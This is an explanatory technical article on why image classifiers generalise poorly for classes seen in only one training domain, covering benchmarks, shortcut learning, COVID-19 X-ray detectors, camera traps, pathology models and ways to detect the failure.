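# Classes seen in only one training domain: why they generalise poorly, and whether shared classes and feature regularisation help

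## Domains, classes and the combinations a training set contains

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several sources, called domains, so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. The model is typically an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The sources might be photographs, paintings and cartoons, or the scanners of several hospitals. Most methods assume that each class has examples from more than one source. Real collections, however, often contain classes that appear in only one source, and classifiers tend to recognise these classes poorly in a new source. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023) named them "domain-linked" classes in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes* and proposed a training method for them, FOND.

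### Source domains and target domains

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution. *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), defines it as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, which gives the probability of each picture occurring with each class name. Two domains can therefore differ in how their pictures look, in how often each class occurs, or in both. A class may even have probability zero in one domain but not in another.

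The source domains supply the training data, and the target domain is the one on which the model has to work. In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data during training, not even unlabelled images. Domain adaptation, a related field, lets the developer use unlabelled target data.

Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on automatically sorting the cells in patients' blood samples into types such as lymphocytes. Each patient was a separate domain because measurements shifted from patient to patient. A classifier built on past patients therefore did not carry over to new ones, and collecting training data for each new patient was impractical.

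A classifier can lose most of its accuracy when the domain changes. Zhou and colleagues recount a 2011 experiment in which Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in Caltech101, a collection of photographs. It was right 99.6% of the time on other Caltech101 pictures but 11.8% of the time on LabelMe, another collection of photographs. The experiment was done before deep networks took over image recognition, and later features narrowed such gaps considerably but did not close them.

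### Feature extractor, classifier head and ERM

A neural image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. The classifier head turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write the classifier as f(x) = w(φ(x)), where φ is the extractor and w is the head. In the experiments discussed here, one extractor and one head serve all classes and domains. The network can therefore predict "horse" for a sketch even if its training data contained no sketches of horses.

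The plainest way to train the two parts is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The developer pools the images of all the source domains and adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training images, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its class. The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake. The formula has no term for the domain, so a photograph of a dog and a cartoon of a dog count equally. Nothing in the objective directly rewards the model for giving the two similar features.

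### Filled and empty cells

Whether a class generalises poorly depends on which combinations of class and domain the training set contains. The following table shows an invented training set with three source domains and five classes. The target domain is sketches.

| Class | Photo (source) | Art (source) | Cartoon (source) | Sketch (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | images | images | images | test only |
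| Dog | images | images | none | test only |
| Guitar | none | images | images | test only |
| Horse | images | none | none | test only |
| Giraffe | none | none | images | test only |

Each cell is a class–domain pair, meaning one class in one domain. Of the 15 pairs in the source columns, nine have images. The other six have no training examples and are called missing pairs. Horse and giraffe are domain-linked classes because each occurs in exactly one source domain, while person, dog and guitar are domain-shared classes because each occurs in at least two. Kaai and colleagues draw the same distinction with coloured shapes, where colour is the domain and shape is the class. Their training set has circles in several colours but triangles in only one.

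The formal version is in Kaai (2024), in *Addressing Data Scarcity in Domain Generalization for Computer Vision Applications*, a master's thesis that develops the work on FOND. Call the source domains S₁ to S_K, and let Yᵢ be the set of classes that occur in Sᵢ. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

Y_L = { y : y ∈ Yᵢ for exactly one i } (domain-linked)

Y_S = { y : y ∈ Yᵢ for two or more i } (domain-shared)

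Each class in the training set belongs to exactly one of these two sets. With K source domains, a domain-linked class appears in only one, so K − 1 of its class–domain pairs are missing from the training set.

Whether a class is domain-linked or domain-shared depends on how many domains it appears in, not how many images it has, so a domain-linked class need not be rare. If a training set has ten thousand photographs of horses but no horses in its art and cartoon folders, "horse" is domain-linked. Adding one painting of a horse would make the class domain-shared, although a single picture can hardly teach a network much about how horses look in paint. The label also depends on the training set, so it can change when somebody adds data or redraws the boundaries between domains, for example by treating each camera as a separate domain.

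Kaai makes the closed-set assumption that every class in the target domain occurs in at least one source domain: Y_T = Y₁ ∪ … ∪ Y_K. He also assumes that no single source domain contains all the classes. The table above satisfies both conditions. Open-set methods, by contrast, must also reject pictures of classes that were absent from the training data.

### A new domain, or a missing pair in a familiar one

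A model trained on the combinations in a table like this can be tested in two ways. In a new-domain test, it is tested on a domain whose whole column was empty in training. The model trains on photographs, art and cartoons, then classifies sketches of all five classes. The sketch style is new for every class, and the test shows whether the model does worse on horse and giraffe than on person, dog and guitar.

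A missing-pair test combines a source domain with a class that was seen in training only in other domains, such as horses in cartoons. The network has trained on cartoon people, guitars and giraffes, but not on cartoon horses. Its training on cartoons could help, because the extractor has already been fitted to drawn outlines and flat colour. It could also do harm, because every four-legged animal among the training cartoons was a giraffe. The term "target domain" does not really fit this test, since the test domain is also a source domain.

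Both problems occur in medicine. The new-domain problem arises when a hospital installs a diagnostic model trained elsewhere. If the hospital's own scans were in the training set, but it had no patient with a certain disease until the following year, that is the missing-pair problem. Success on one problem does not establish success on the other, and Kaai's experiments all test the new-domain problem.

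### PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome

The experiments on domain-linked classes use three older image collections. The last column of the table gives the average number of images per class–domain pair.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images | Mean images per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 image styles | 7 | 9,991 | about 357 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 5 | 10,729 | about 536 |
| OfficeHome | 4 image styles | 65 | 15,588 | about 60 |

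*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, which is named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Its classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Li and colleagues assembled it from existing photo and sketch collections and from Google Images, keeping the classes these sources shared. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, so holding out the sketches removes well over a third of the data, while holding out the photographs removes a sixth.

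VLCS combines four collections of ordinary photographs: PASCAL VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Its classes are bird, car, chair, dog and person. The collections differ in scenery and viewpoint, with more urban pictures in one and more rural ones in another, but a casual viewer might not notice that they are separate domains. Caltech101 and LabelMe are the pair behind the fall from 99.6% to 11.8%.

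Li and colleagues built PACS because they thought photo-only benchmarks of this kind were too easy. To compare the two kinds of benchmark, they averaged the features of each domain's images and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the source domains and the held-out one. The divergence was clearly larger for PACS. They also argued that photographs are easy to collect but sketches and paintings in a given style are scarce, so models need to learn about them from other material.

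*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects from offices and homes. The domains are Art, Clipart, Product (objects without a background, gathered from Amazon) and Real-World (ordinary photographs). With so many classes, each combination of class and domain has few images. The smallest class in Art has 15 images, and if an experimenter makes that class domain-linked to Art, the network sees only those 15 images of it during training.

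All three benchmarks include images for every combination of domain and class. Researchers who study domain-linked classes therefore create missing combinations by leaving images out of training. This lets them control which classes are linked and how many, and they can use the removed combinations for testing. However, combinations removed at random may not behave like those that are missing for a real-world reason.

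### The DomainBed protocol

By 2020 dozens of methods had been published, but their scores were hard to compare because each paper used its own networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz responded with DomainBed, a software testbed that runs every method under the same conditions. Its first release had nine algorithms and seven datasets, including the three above.

The protocol holds out one domain, trains on the rest and tests on the held-out one, then repeats this for each domain. In the PACS example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), one run trains on photographs, art and cartoons and tests on sketches. For each method and each held-out domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (values, such as the learning rate, that training does not set). It splits each domain 80 to 20 and uses the smaller part to choose among the 20 models. It runs the whole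 process three times with new random choices and reports the mean and standard error. For one method on PACS, this means training at least 240 networks.

Under these conditions ERM held up remarkably well. It averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets when the models were chosen on data from the source domains, and the best of the eight other algorithms reached 67.2%. These are figures from 2020, but they explain why ERM remains the baseline to beat. The averages also cover wide differences between hidden domains:

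| Benchmark | ERM accuracy (%) on each hidden domain |
|---|---|
| PACS | photo 97.8, art 88.1, sketch 79.1, cartoon 77.9 |
| VLCS | Caltech101 97.6, VOC2007 76.4, SUN09 72.2, LabelMe 63.3 |
| OfficeHome | Real-World 77.3, Product 76.5, Art 62.7, Clipart 53.4 |

Every source domain in these runs contained every class, so the results show how a change of domain affects accuracy when no combination of class and domain is missing. Average accuracy is lower on VLCS than on PACS (77.4% against 85.7%), even though the VLCS domains look more alike. Low accuracy on a hidden domain does not by itself indicate a large shift, since some domains are difficult even for a model trained on them.

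Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that the benchmarks were realistic. They pointed out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a few cartoons, and they suggested medical images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities, as more realistic tasks.

They also insisted that the rule for choosing among trained models is part of a method. DomainBed offers three such rules, and empty cells cause problems for all three. The first measures accuracy on images held out from the source domains. These images come from the same filled cells as the training data, so in the example above every horse among them is in a photograph, and a model that recognises horses only in photographs can score perfectly.

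The second rule, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation (a name that also describes the test protocol), removes each source domain in turn, trains a model on the others and tests it on the one removed. Removing the photographs also removes every horse from the training data, so the model fails on horses whatever its hyperparameters. The remaining rule, the oracle, selects a model using labelled images from the target domain. Only the oracle can measure how well a model recognises a domain-linked class outside that class's own domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark, because it uses data that the developer is not supposed to have.

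## How a classifier learns to treat the domain as evidence of the class

If none of the sketches in a training set show horses, a classifier trained on that set learns that sketches are never horses, along with more useful patterns. It then applies this pattern to new pictures, where some sketches do show horses. A pattern that holds in the training data but fails where people use the model is called a spurious correlation.

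### The dog-and-horse calculation

The training set contains 100 photographs of dogs, 100 sketches of dogs, 100 photographs of horses and no sketches of horses. In both photographs and sketches, 90% of horses and 10% of dogs have a horse-like outline. The outline is therefore evidence for "horse", because it is nine times as common among horses as among dogs.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of horse against dog are the shape odds multiplied by the ratio of horses to dogs among pictures of that style. A count of zero horse sketches would make "horse" impossible for any sketch, so the calculation adds one imaginary picture, called a pseudo-count, to each of the four class–domain pairs.

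| Picture with a horse-like outline | Shape odds | Horses to dogs in that style | Combined odds | Probability of "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 9 | 101/101 | 9 | 90% |
| Sketch | 9 | 1/101 | 0.089 | 8% |

The outline is equally horse-like in both rows, and only the style differs.

The 8% comes from a rule that fits the training set better than shape alone does. Ten of the 100 dog sketches have a horse-like outline, and the set has no horse sketches, so every horse-shaped sketch in training is a dog. A classifier that used shape alone would get 270 of the 300 training pictures right. Calling every sketch a dog, and using shape only for photographs, raises the score to 280. On equal numbers of dog and horse sketches, however, this rule would be right half the time, while shape alone would be right 90% of the time.

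Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest on average when the model is Bayes-optimal, meaning that its probabilities match the true class frequencies among pictures with the same cues. Under this training distribution, the Bayes-optimal probability of "horse" for a horse-shaped sketch is zero, so fitting the distribution better pushes the model towards the wrong answer. More data of the same kind does too: with 10,000 pictures in each filled pair, the probability of "horse" falls from 8% to 0.09%. Doubling only the horse photographs leaves it at 8%, because they do not change the ratio of horses to dogs among sketches. A sharper shape cue would help, but it would have to favour "horse" by more than 101 to 1 before the model chose that class.

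*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing mostly on water, from those that sampling creates. Either kind can arise when a class is missing from a domain. The missing horse sketches are a result of sampling, since people do draw horses, but a disease may really be almost absent from one hospital's patients.

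### From sketches to an unfamiliar style

A new domain, such as cartoons, matches neither row of the table exactly. How the network classifies a cartoon depends on how closely its features for that cartoon resemble those of the training sketches and photographs. These features do contain information about the domain. Kaai and colleagues plotted ERM's features on PACS and found that each class split into sub-clusters by domain.

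By the same calculation, the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 82% for a horse-like outline if the picture's style is equally typical of the training photographs and the training sketches. If the style is ten times as typical of the sketches, the probability drops to 47% and the classifier chooses "dog". If it is a hundred times as typical, the probability is 15%. A sketch-like target domain therefore suppresses "horse" well before its pictures become indistinguishable from sketches.

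A photo-like target produces the opposite error. Suppose the training set also contains 100 cow sketches and no cow photographs, and shape separates cows from horses by 9 to 1. In a photo-like domain, the classifier gives a cow-shaped picture an 8% probability of being a cow and a 92% probability of being a horse, ignoring dogs. Given 100 horses and 100 cows, it labels all 200 as horses. Its recall for "horse", the share of real horses that it finds, is 100%, but its precision, the share of its "horse" labels that are correct, is 50%. In a sketch-like domain, it labels all 200 as cows, and its recall for "horse" is zero.

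Accuracy computed class by class, as in the FOND experiments, is recall, so cows mislabelled as horses lower only the accuracy for cows. A remedy that raised the "horse" score for every image would find more horses but also mislabel more cows, so it can't be judged by accuracy on horses alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found this kind of trade-off between accuracy on the worst-served group and worst-case precision.

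### Why networks use an easy cue when a better one is available

The calculation assumes that shape is unreliable, yet a person rarely mistakes a competent sketch of a horse for a dog. If shape were a perfect cue, no dog sketch would look like a horse, so the training set would contain no horse-shaped sketches and the Bayes-optimal predictor could ignore style. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between perfect and imperfect cues, and shows that ordinary training can still rely on a spurious cue when a perfect one is available.

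Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In its toy example, a small fully connected network learned to tell stars from moons using training images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network used position instead of shape, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the class. Test images with the original layout could not have exposed this, because position and shape give the same answers on them. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that much larger datasets still contain opportunities for shortcuts.

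Whether a network uses a cue depends partly on how easily it can extract that cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the class. They generated images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, with each colour giving partial information about the class. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, even if the square was the more reliable cue. They compared against an optimal classifier because some use of a correlated cue can be statistically justified. In separate tests on synthetic data, deeper networks showed more of this excess reliance. Image style is plausibly highly available, since the flat white of a sketch can fill most of the picture while an outline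 occupies a few thin strokes.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) identified two mechanisms by which training arrives at such solutions. They studied linear classifiers on tasks where the stable cue predicts the class perfectly.

The mechanism called statistical skew starts with the first updates, when every example has about the same loss. Each cue's weight then changes in proportion to how often the cue agrees with the class minus how often it disagrees. In the dog-and-horse set with perfect shape, shape agrees in all 300 pictures. The rule "sketch means dog, photograph means horse" agrees in 200 and disagrees in 100, so the weight on style grows one third as much as the weight on shape, if the two cues have the same numerical scale. Later updates can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. In the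 linear case, the relative weight of the spurious cue falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it means increasing the training time from t to roughly t².

One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks, using a dataset in which a spurious cue agreed with the class exactly half the time. The images in which the cue agreed with the class were copied until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new pictures, so it changes only the proportions. Networks trained on the copied version relied more on the spurious cue, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

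Geometric skew arises because linear classifiers trained by gradient descent tend towards the smallest weights that separate the classes with a given margin, meaning the distance by which each example clears the decision boundary. Separating many examples by the stable cue takes larger weights than separating a few, probably because a larger set includes more difficult cases. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious cue for most examples and the stable cue for the exceptions. In the dog-and-horse set, the exceptions are the 100 dog photographs. If horses are seen only in photographs and cows only in sketches, there are no exceptions, and style alone separates the two classes perfectly. If this account carries over to deep networks, the worst confusions should occur between classes linked to different domains.

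Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each example had a feature that always matched the class, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times larger in scale, and 298 columns of noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but when they reversed the shortcut so that it matched only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, which is worse than guessing. The model had relied on the shortcut where it worked and used the noise to fit the remaining training examples.

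The proposed remedy is a loss that encourages the same margin on every example. In a linear version of the dog-and-horse task where shape predicts the class perfectly, a classifier with equal margins on dog photographs and dog sketches would put no weight on style. This constraint comes from the dogs because they occur in both domains, and horses and cows alone would not provide it.

Another approach is to train a model of how the pictures in each class look, and assign a new picture to the class whose model gives it the highest probability. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They point out that once an ordinary classifier can label most examples confidently from an easy cue, its loss flattens and little training signal remains for learning anything else. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue, their method raised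 accuracy on the worst group from 32.2% with ERM to 79.4%. Accuracy on tissue slides from an unseen hospital rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. The network designs differed as well as the training objectives, so the gain may not be due to the objective alone. The method also wouldn't by itself make up for a missing pair of class and domain, because a model of horses fitted only to photographs may well assign a low probability to a sketch of one.

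### Controlled tests on X-rays and sound

The same pattern appears in hospital data without artificial cues. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset or two, and tested both versions on both sources. Across four datasets and nine labels, adding the second dataset lowered accuracy on the worst group in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the added data came from one of the two test sources.

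The researchers attribute the declines to differences in disease rates between hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the images in one dataset and 1.31% in another, so knowing the source alone changes the odds of pneumonia by a factor of about 5.5. The network can easily identify the source. A model given only the central 8 × 8 pixels picked the right dataset out of four 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 comparisons with a decline, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis matched a guess based on the hospital and fell for the rest. A general loss of quality would not produce this split. Dataset size does not explain the declines either, because they became slightly more common (51% of comparisons) when the researchers held the number of images constant.

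Compton and colleagues also removed images until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those 45 models beat training on a single hospital. The remedy does not work for a domain-linked class, because if one hospital has no images showing a disease, equalising the rates would require discarding every such image from the other.

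More recent tests use sound recordings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares models trained on clean sounds with models trained on the same classes accompanied by a particular background sound. It tests each model with and without the background. Four pairings, including birds with wind and cars with male speech, showed signs of a shortcut. Dogs paired with a ticking clock did not, since removing the clock made no significant difference. A correlation in the training data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but a given network may not learn it. The strength of the correlation can also matter. In *SpurAudio* (2026), which tests classifiers that see only one or five examples per class, accuracy fell step by step as the backgrounds of different classes overlapped more.

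### Three causes that occur together

A domain-linked class can do badly for reasons other than the domain cue:

- **The domain predicts the class.** The classifier may recognise the horse's outline in a sketch and still overrule it, as in the table above.
- **The class varies too little in training.** The network has seen horses only in photographs, so it may have learned coat texture and lighting, which a sketch lacks. The shape cue itself then weakens. If its odds fell from 9 to 1 to 2 to 1 in sketches, "horse" would get only 67% even with no penalty for style.
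- **The class has fewer examples.** Leaving out the horse sketches also halves the number of horse pictures.

Kaai and colleagues attribute the failure to the first two causes combined. Without variation across domains, they argue, an algorithm struggles to separate features of the class from features of the domain. The formula in *Change is Hard* splits the prediction into separate terms for the object's core features, for attributes such as style, and for how common the class is. In the dog-and-horse example, the 101-fold penalty on "horse" in sketches is the product of a factor of about 51 for style and about 2 for the smaller number of horses. However, the formula treats the core features as stable, so it cannot show how much the shape cue has weakened.

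Comparing domain-linked with domain-shared classes on a benchmark does not separate the causes of poor generalisation, because removing a class from a domain usually also removes training images. Other experiments vary such factors independently. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) controls spurious correlation, scarce attribute values and unseen attribute values. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) adds coloured squares to create a cue, and separately withholds subclasses, for example by training on roses and testing on tulips.

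A similar experiment for domain-linked classes could use the copying technique of Nagarajan and colleagues. An empty class-domain pair has no images to copy, so the experiment would start with a nearly empty one. Every training set below has 100 photographs and 100 sketches of dogs, and the loss is weighted so that horses count as much as dogs overall.

| Training set | Horse photos | Horse sketches | Does style predict the class? |
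|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 100 | no |
| Reduced | 55 | 55 | no |
| Copied | 100 | 10, each repeated 10 times | no |
| Uneven | 100 | 10 | yes |

The drop in accuracy on horses from Full to Reduced measures the effect of having fewer examples. Reduced and Copied both have 110 distinct horse pictures, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of having fewer different sketches. Copied and Uneven contain the same pictures, and the difference in accuracy between them comes from the domain cue. The test pictures should stay fixed throughout, as in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which uses the same unseen class–domain pairs to test models trained on different mixtures.

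One weakness is that a network can memorise ten repeated sketches, which would make low variety seem more harmful than it is. Randomly cropping and distorting the copies would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The answer affects which remedy to choose. More horse photographs could make up for a shortage of examples, but they would not remove the penalty on sketches. If low variety is the main problem, the network needs to learn elsewhere how animals change from photograph to sketch, and it might learn this from the dogs.

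## Where single-domain classes occur in practice and how to detect the failure

Outside benchmarks, a class usually ends up in one domain because of how people collected the data. Kaai gives the example of factory inspection, where some defects occur only on one type of product, and lists healthcare, autonomous driving and fraud detection as fields with the same problem. COVID-19 is a well-documented case of a single-domain class in chest X-ray data.

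### COVID-19 detectors and their X-ray repositories

In 2020 several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them had taken their positive images from one repository and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. The journal version followed in 2021. They assembled two datasets from four repositories:

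| Dataset | Repository | X-rays | COVID-positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ChestX-ray14, one US hospital | 112,120 | 0 |
| I | GitHub-COVID, journal figures and websites | 408 | 312 |
| II | PadChest, one hospital in Valencia | 96,270 | 0 |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+, several hospitals in the Valencia region | 1,596 | 1,596 |

If each repository counts as a domain, "COVID-positive" is completely domain-linked in both datasets. "COVID-negative" is also domain-linked in Dataset II, so that dataset has no shared class. The only overlap in Dataset I is the 96 negative images in GitHub-COVID.

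DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On new images from the dataset it was trained on, the Dataset I network scored 0.992 and the Dataset II network scored 0.995. On each other's dataset, they scored 0.76 and 0.70 respectively. The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%.

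The internal scores were not good evidence, because a rule that ignored the lungs and classified each image by its source would have beaten the networks on both datasets. By the counts in the table, calling every GitHub-COVID image positive would give an AUC of 0.9996 on Dataset I, and the equivalent rule would give an AUC of 1 on Dataset II.

DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so network size did not explain it. The positive images might also have differed between datasets, because X-rays in journal articles probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone with a positive laboratory test. They relabelled Dataset II so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The external AUC was then 0.74, still far below the internal score of 0.973.

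They then looked for the cues that the network used:

1. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted image edges, arrows and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.
2. The researchers trained image-editing networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The edits changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also changed the side markers and the borders. The detector usually assigned the edited images to the new class.
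3. They exchanged the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to almost even. The positive image's fell from 10.00 to 4.37, so it stayed positive. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

The marker swap is the strongest evidence of the three because it changes one cue and measures the effect, but the published example uses only one pair of images.

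Even the external scores may be too high. Networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with an AUC of about 0.95 or more on the other dataset. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use either cue in a new hospital, and an external test would not reveal this if the cue was also associated with the disease there. In these datasets, relying on beam direction would hurt the detector, because the association reverses between them. Front-entry views make up 58% of the positive repository and 5% of the negative one in Dataset II, but 26% and 40% in Dataset I.

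### Animals that appear at few camera traps

Ecologists photograph wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The iWildCam benchmark, part of the *WILDS* (2020) collection, treats each camera as a domain. Its training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras, and its main test uses 48 other cameras. The benchmark has 182 classes, including "empty", which covers about a third of the images.

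In *WILDS*, ERM's average accuracy was 75.7% on new pictures from the training cameras and 71.6% on pictures from new cameras. Macro F1 fell more, from 47.0 to 31.0. It is the unweighted average of each class's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Some of the fall may come from differences in the species present in the two test sets, but *WILDS* attributes it mainly to networks that associate particular species with particular locations. Giving every class equal weight in training resulted in a lower macro F1 at new cameras, 26.2.

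Species and cameras are strongly linked in iWildCam, but most species probably occur at more than one training camera. *WILDS* does not report how many occur at only one. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) lists 32 cameras that recorded between 7 and 17 classes each. If iWildCam's cameras are similar, each covers less than a tenth of the 182 classes, and most class–domain pairs are missing. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses iWildCam as a stress test for a similar reason, since cues that are useful at some cameras need not be useful at others.

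The benchmark's score for new cameras leaves out any species that appears at only one camera in the whole collection. If that camera is in the training set, the test set contains no pictures of the species. If the camera is in the test set, the species is absent from training, and the organisers remove its pictures. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) followed the same rule.

Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem with deer in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*. Their training set, from ten camera locations in the American Southwest, had 44 deer among 13,553 images, and the standard test set for new locations had none. So they had to label another 16,000 images from 65 new locations, including about 6,000 of deer, to measure the failure. Deer at the familiar locations had looked much easier to classify because almost every test image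 there closely resembled a training image.

### Tissue slides from different medical centres

More recent evidence comes from pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images. Developers use their features to build classifiers, for example of cancer types. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) tested ten public models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre that had prepared the slide. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model.

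When classifiers built on these features got the cancer type wrong, de Jong and colleagues traced the errors to images of other cancer types from the same centre. The horse sketches labelled "dog" are the same kind of error. However, each of these centres evidently supplied more than one cancer type, and it was not shown that any cancer type came from only one centre. The results are evidence for the shortcut in a setting where class and source are at most partly linked.

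Later models have the same problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a study by Kömen and colleagues in which none of the 20 models tested was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) evaluated 20 models with a new robustness measure and found that it closely tracked how much the classifiers built on them relied on shortcuts.

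### How an average hides the failure

Consider an invented model with 65 classes. It recognises 60 of them with 70% accuracy and the other five, all domain-linked, with 15%. The average over classes is

(60 × 70 + 5 × 15) / 65 = 65.8%

which could easily pass for the score of a slightly weaker model with no special problem. Now suppose that a new training method raises the 60 classes to 72% and lowers the five to zero. The average goes up, to 66.5%, although the model no longer recognises the five classes at all. An average over images can be worse still. If the five classes make up 1% of the test images, the original model's accuracy is about 69.5%.

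A milder version of this happened on iWildCam. Fish, the training method introduced in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), raised average accuracy by about 1% over ERM but lowered macro F1 by about 1%, because it improved on common species but got worse on rare ones.

Macro F1 would not be enough to diagnose the invented model either, because it also averages the five classes with the 60. Reporting only the worst group's score is another option, but that score can become useless when groups are small. In the iWildCam experiments of *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), scores for the worst location were nearly degenerate even after filtering to the 35 locations with at least 50 images. Listing each class's result avoids both problems, as long as the list also gives the number of test images for each class.

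### Checking a dataset and a model

**Counting the examples in each class–domain pair** requires no training. It helps to count independent cases as well as images, because camera traps shoot in bursts and the 408 X-rays in GitHub-COVID came from 262 patients. Pairs with very few examples deserve as much attention as pairs with none. The same counts can be used to calculate the score of a rule that predicts the class from the domain alone, like the 0.9996 above. If the model scores about the same as that rule, its score is not evidence that it recognises the class.

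The count cannot show whether the network uses the domain as a cue, and it covers only recorded domains. If a hospital replaced its scanner halfway through the study and nobody logged the change, the table may have no empty cells even though one class was imaged on only one of the scanners.

An evaluation should report **recall and precision for each class**, along with its most common wrong label, on images from a domain not used in training. The signs of a domain shortcut are low recall for a linked class in domains unlike its own and low precision in domains that resemble it, as in the horse-and-cow example.

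These figures are imprecise when the test set is small. If the model gets 3 of 20 images right, recall is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. Precision also depends on how common each class is in the test set, so it can change at a new site even if the model makes the same kinds of error. Neither figure can be used to tell whether the cause is the domain shortcut, low variety or a shortage of examples. The larger problem is that a truly linked class may have no test images from other domains. Images held out from its own domain can't replace them, as the X-ray networks' internal scores show.

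A developer can check for the failure without new images by **making a shared class domain-linked**. This means taking a class that occurs in several domains, deleting its images from all but one, retraining the network and measuring how far the class's recall falls on the target domain. In the invented training set of people, dogs, guitars, horses and giraffes, the developer could delete the paintings of dogs and test on sketches. The deleted paintings can also serve as a missing-pair test.

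The comparison needs a control for the smaller number of images, in which the developer removes the same number of dog images evenly from both domains. The developer should repeat the experiment for several classes, with each domain in turn as the one that remains, and with several random seeds. Results can vary greatly between seeds. On the hospital benchmark in *WILDS*, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten runs with the same settings.

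The measured drop applies only to the class that the developer deleted, so the drop could be much larger for a rare disease with subtle signs than for a common one used as a stand-in. Pretraining can also make the drop look too small, because the network may already have seen the class in other styles. Beery and colleagues guarded against this by removing every animal class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before pretraining their network on it.

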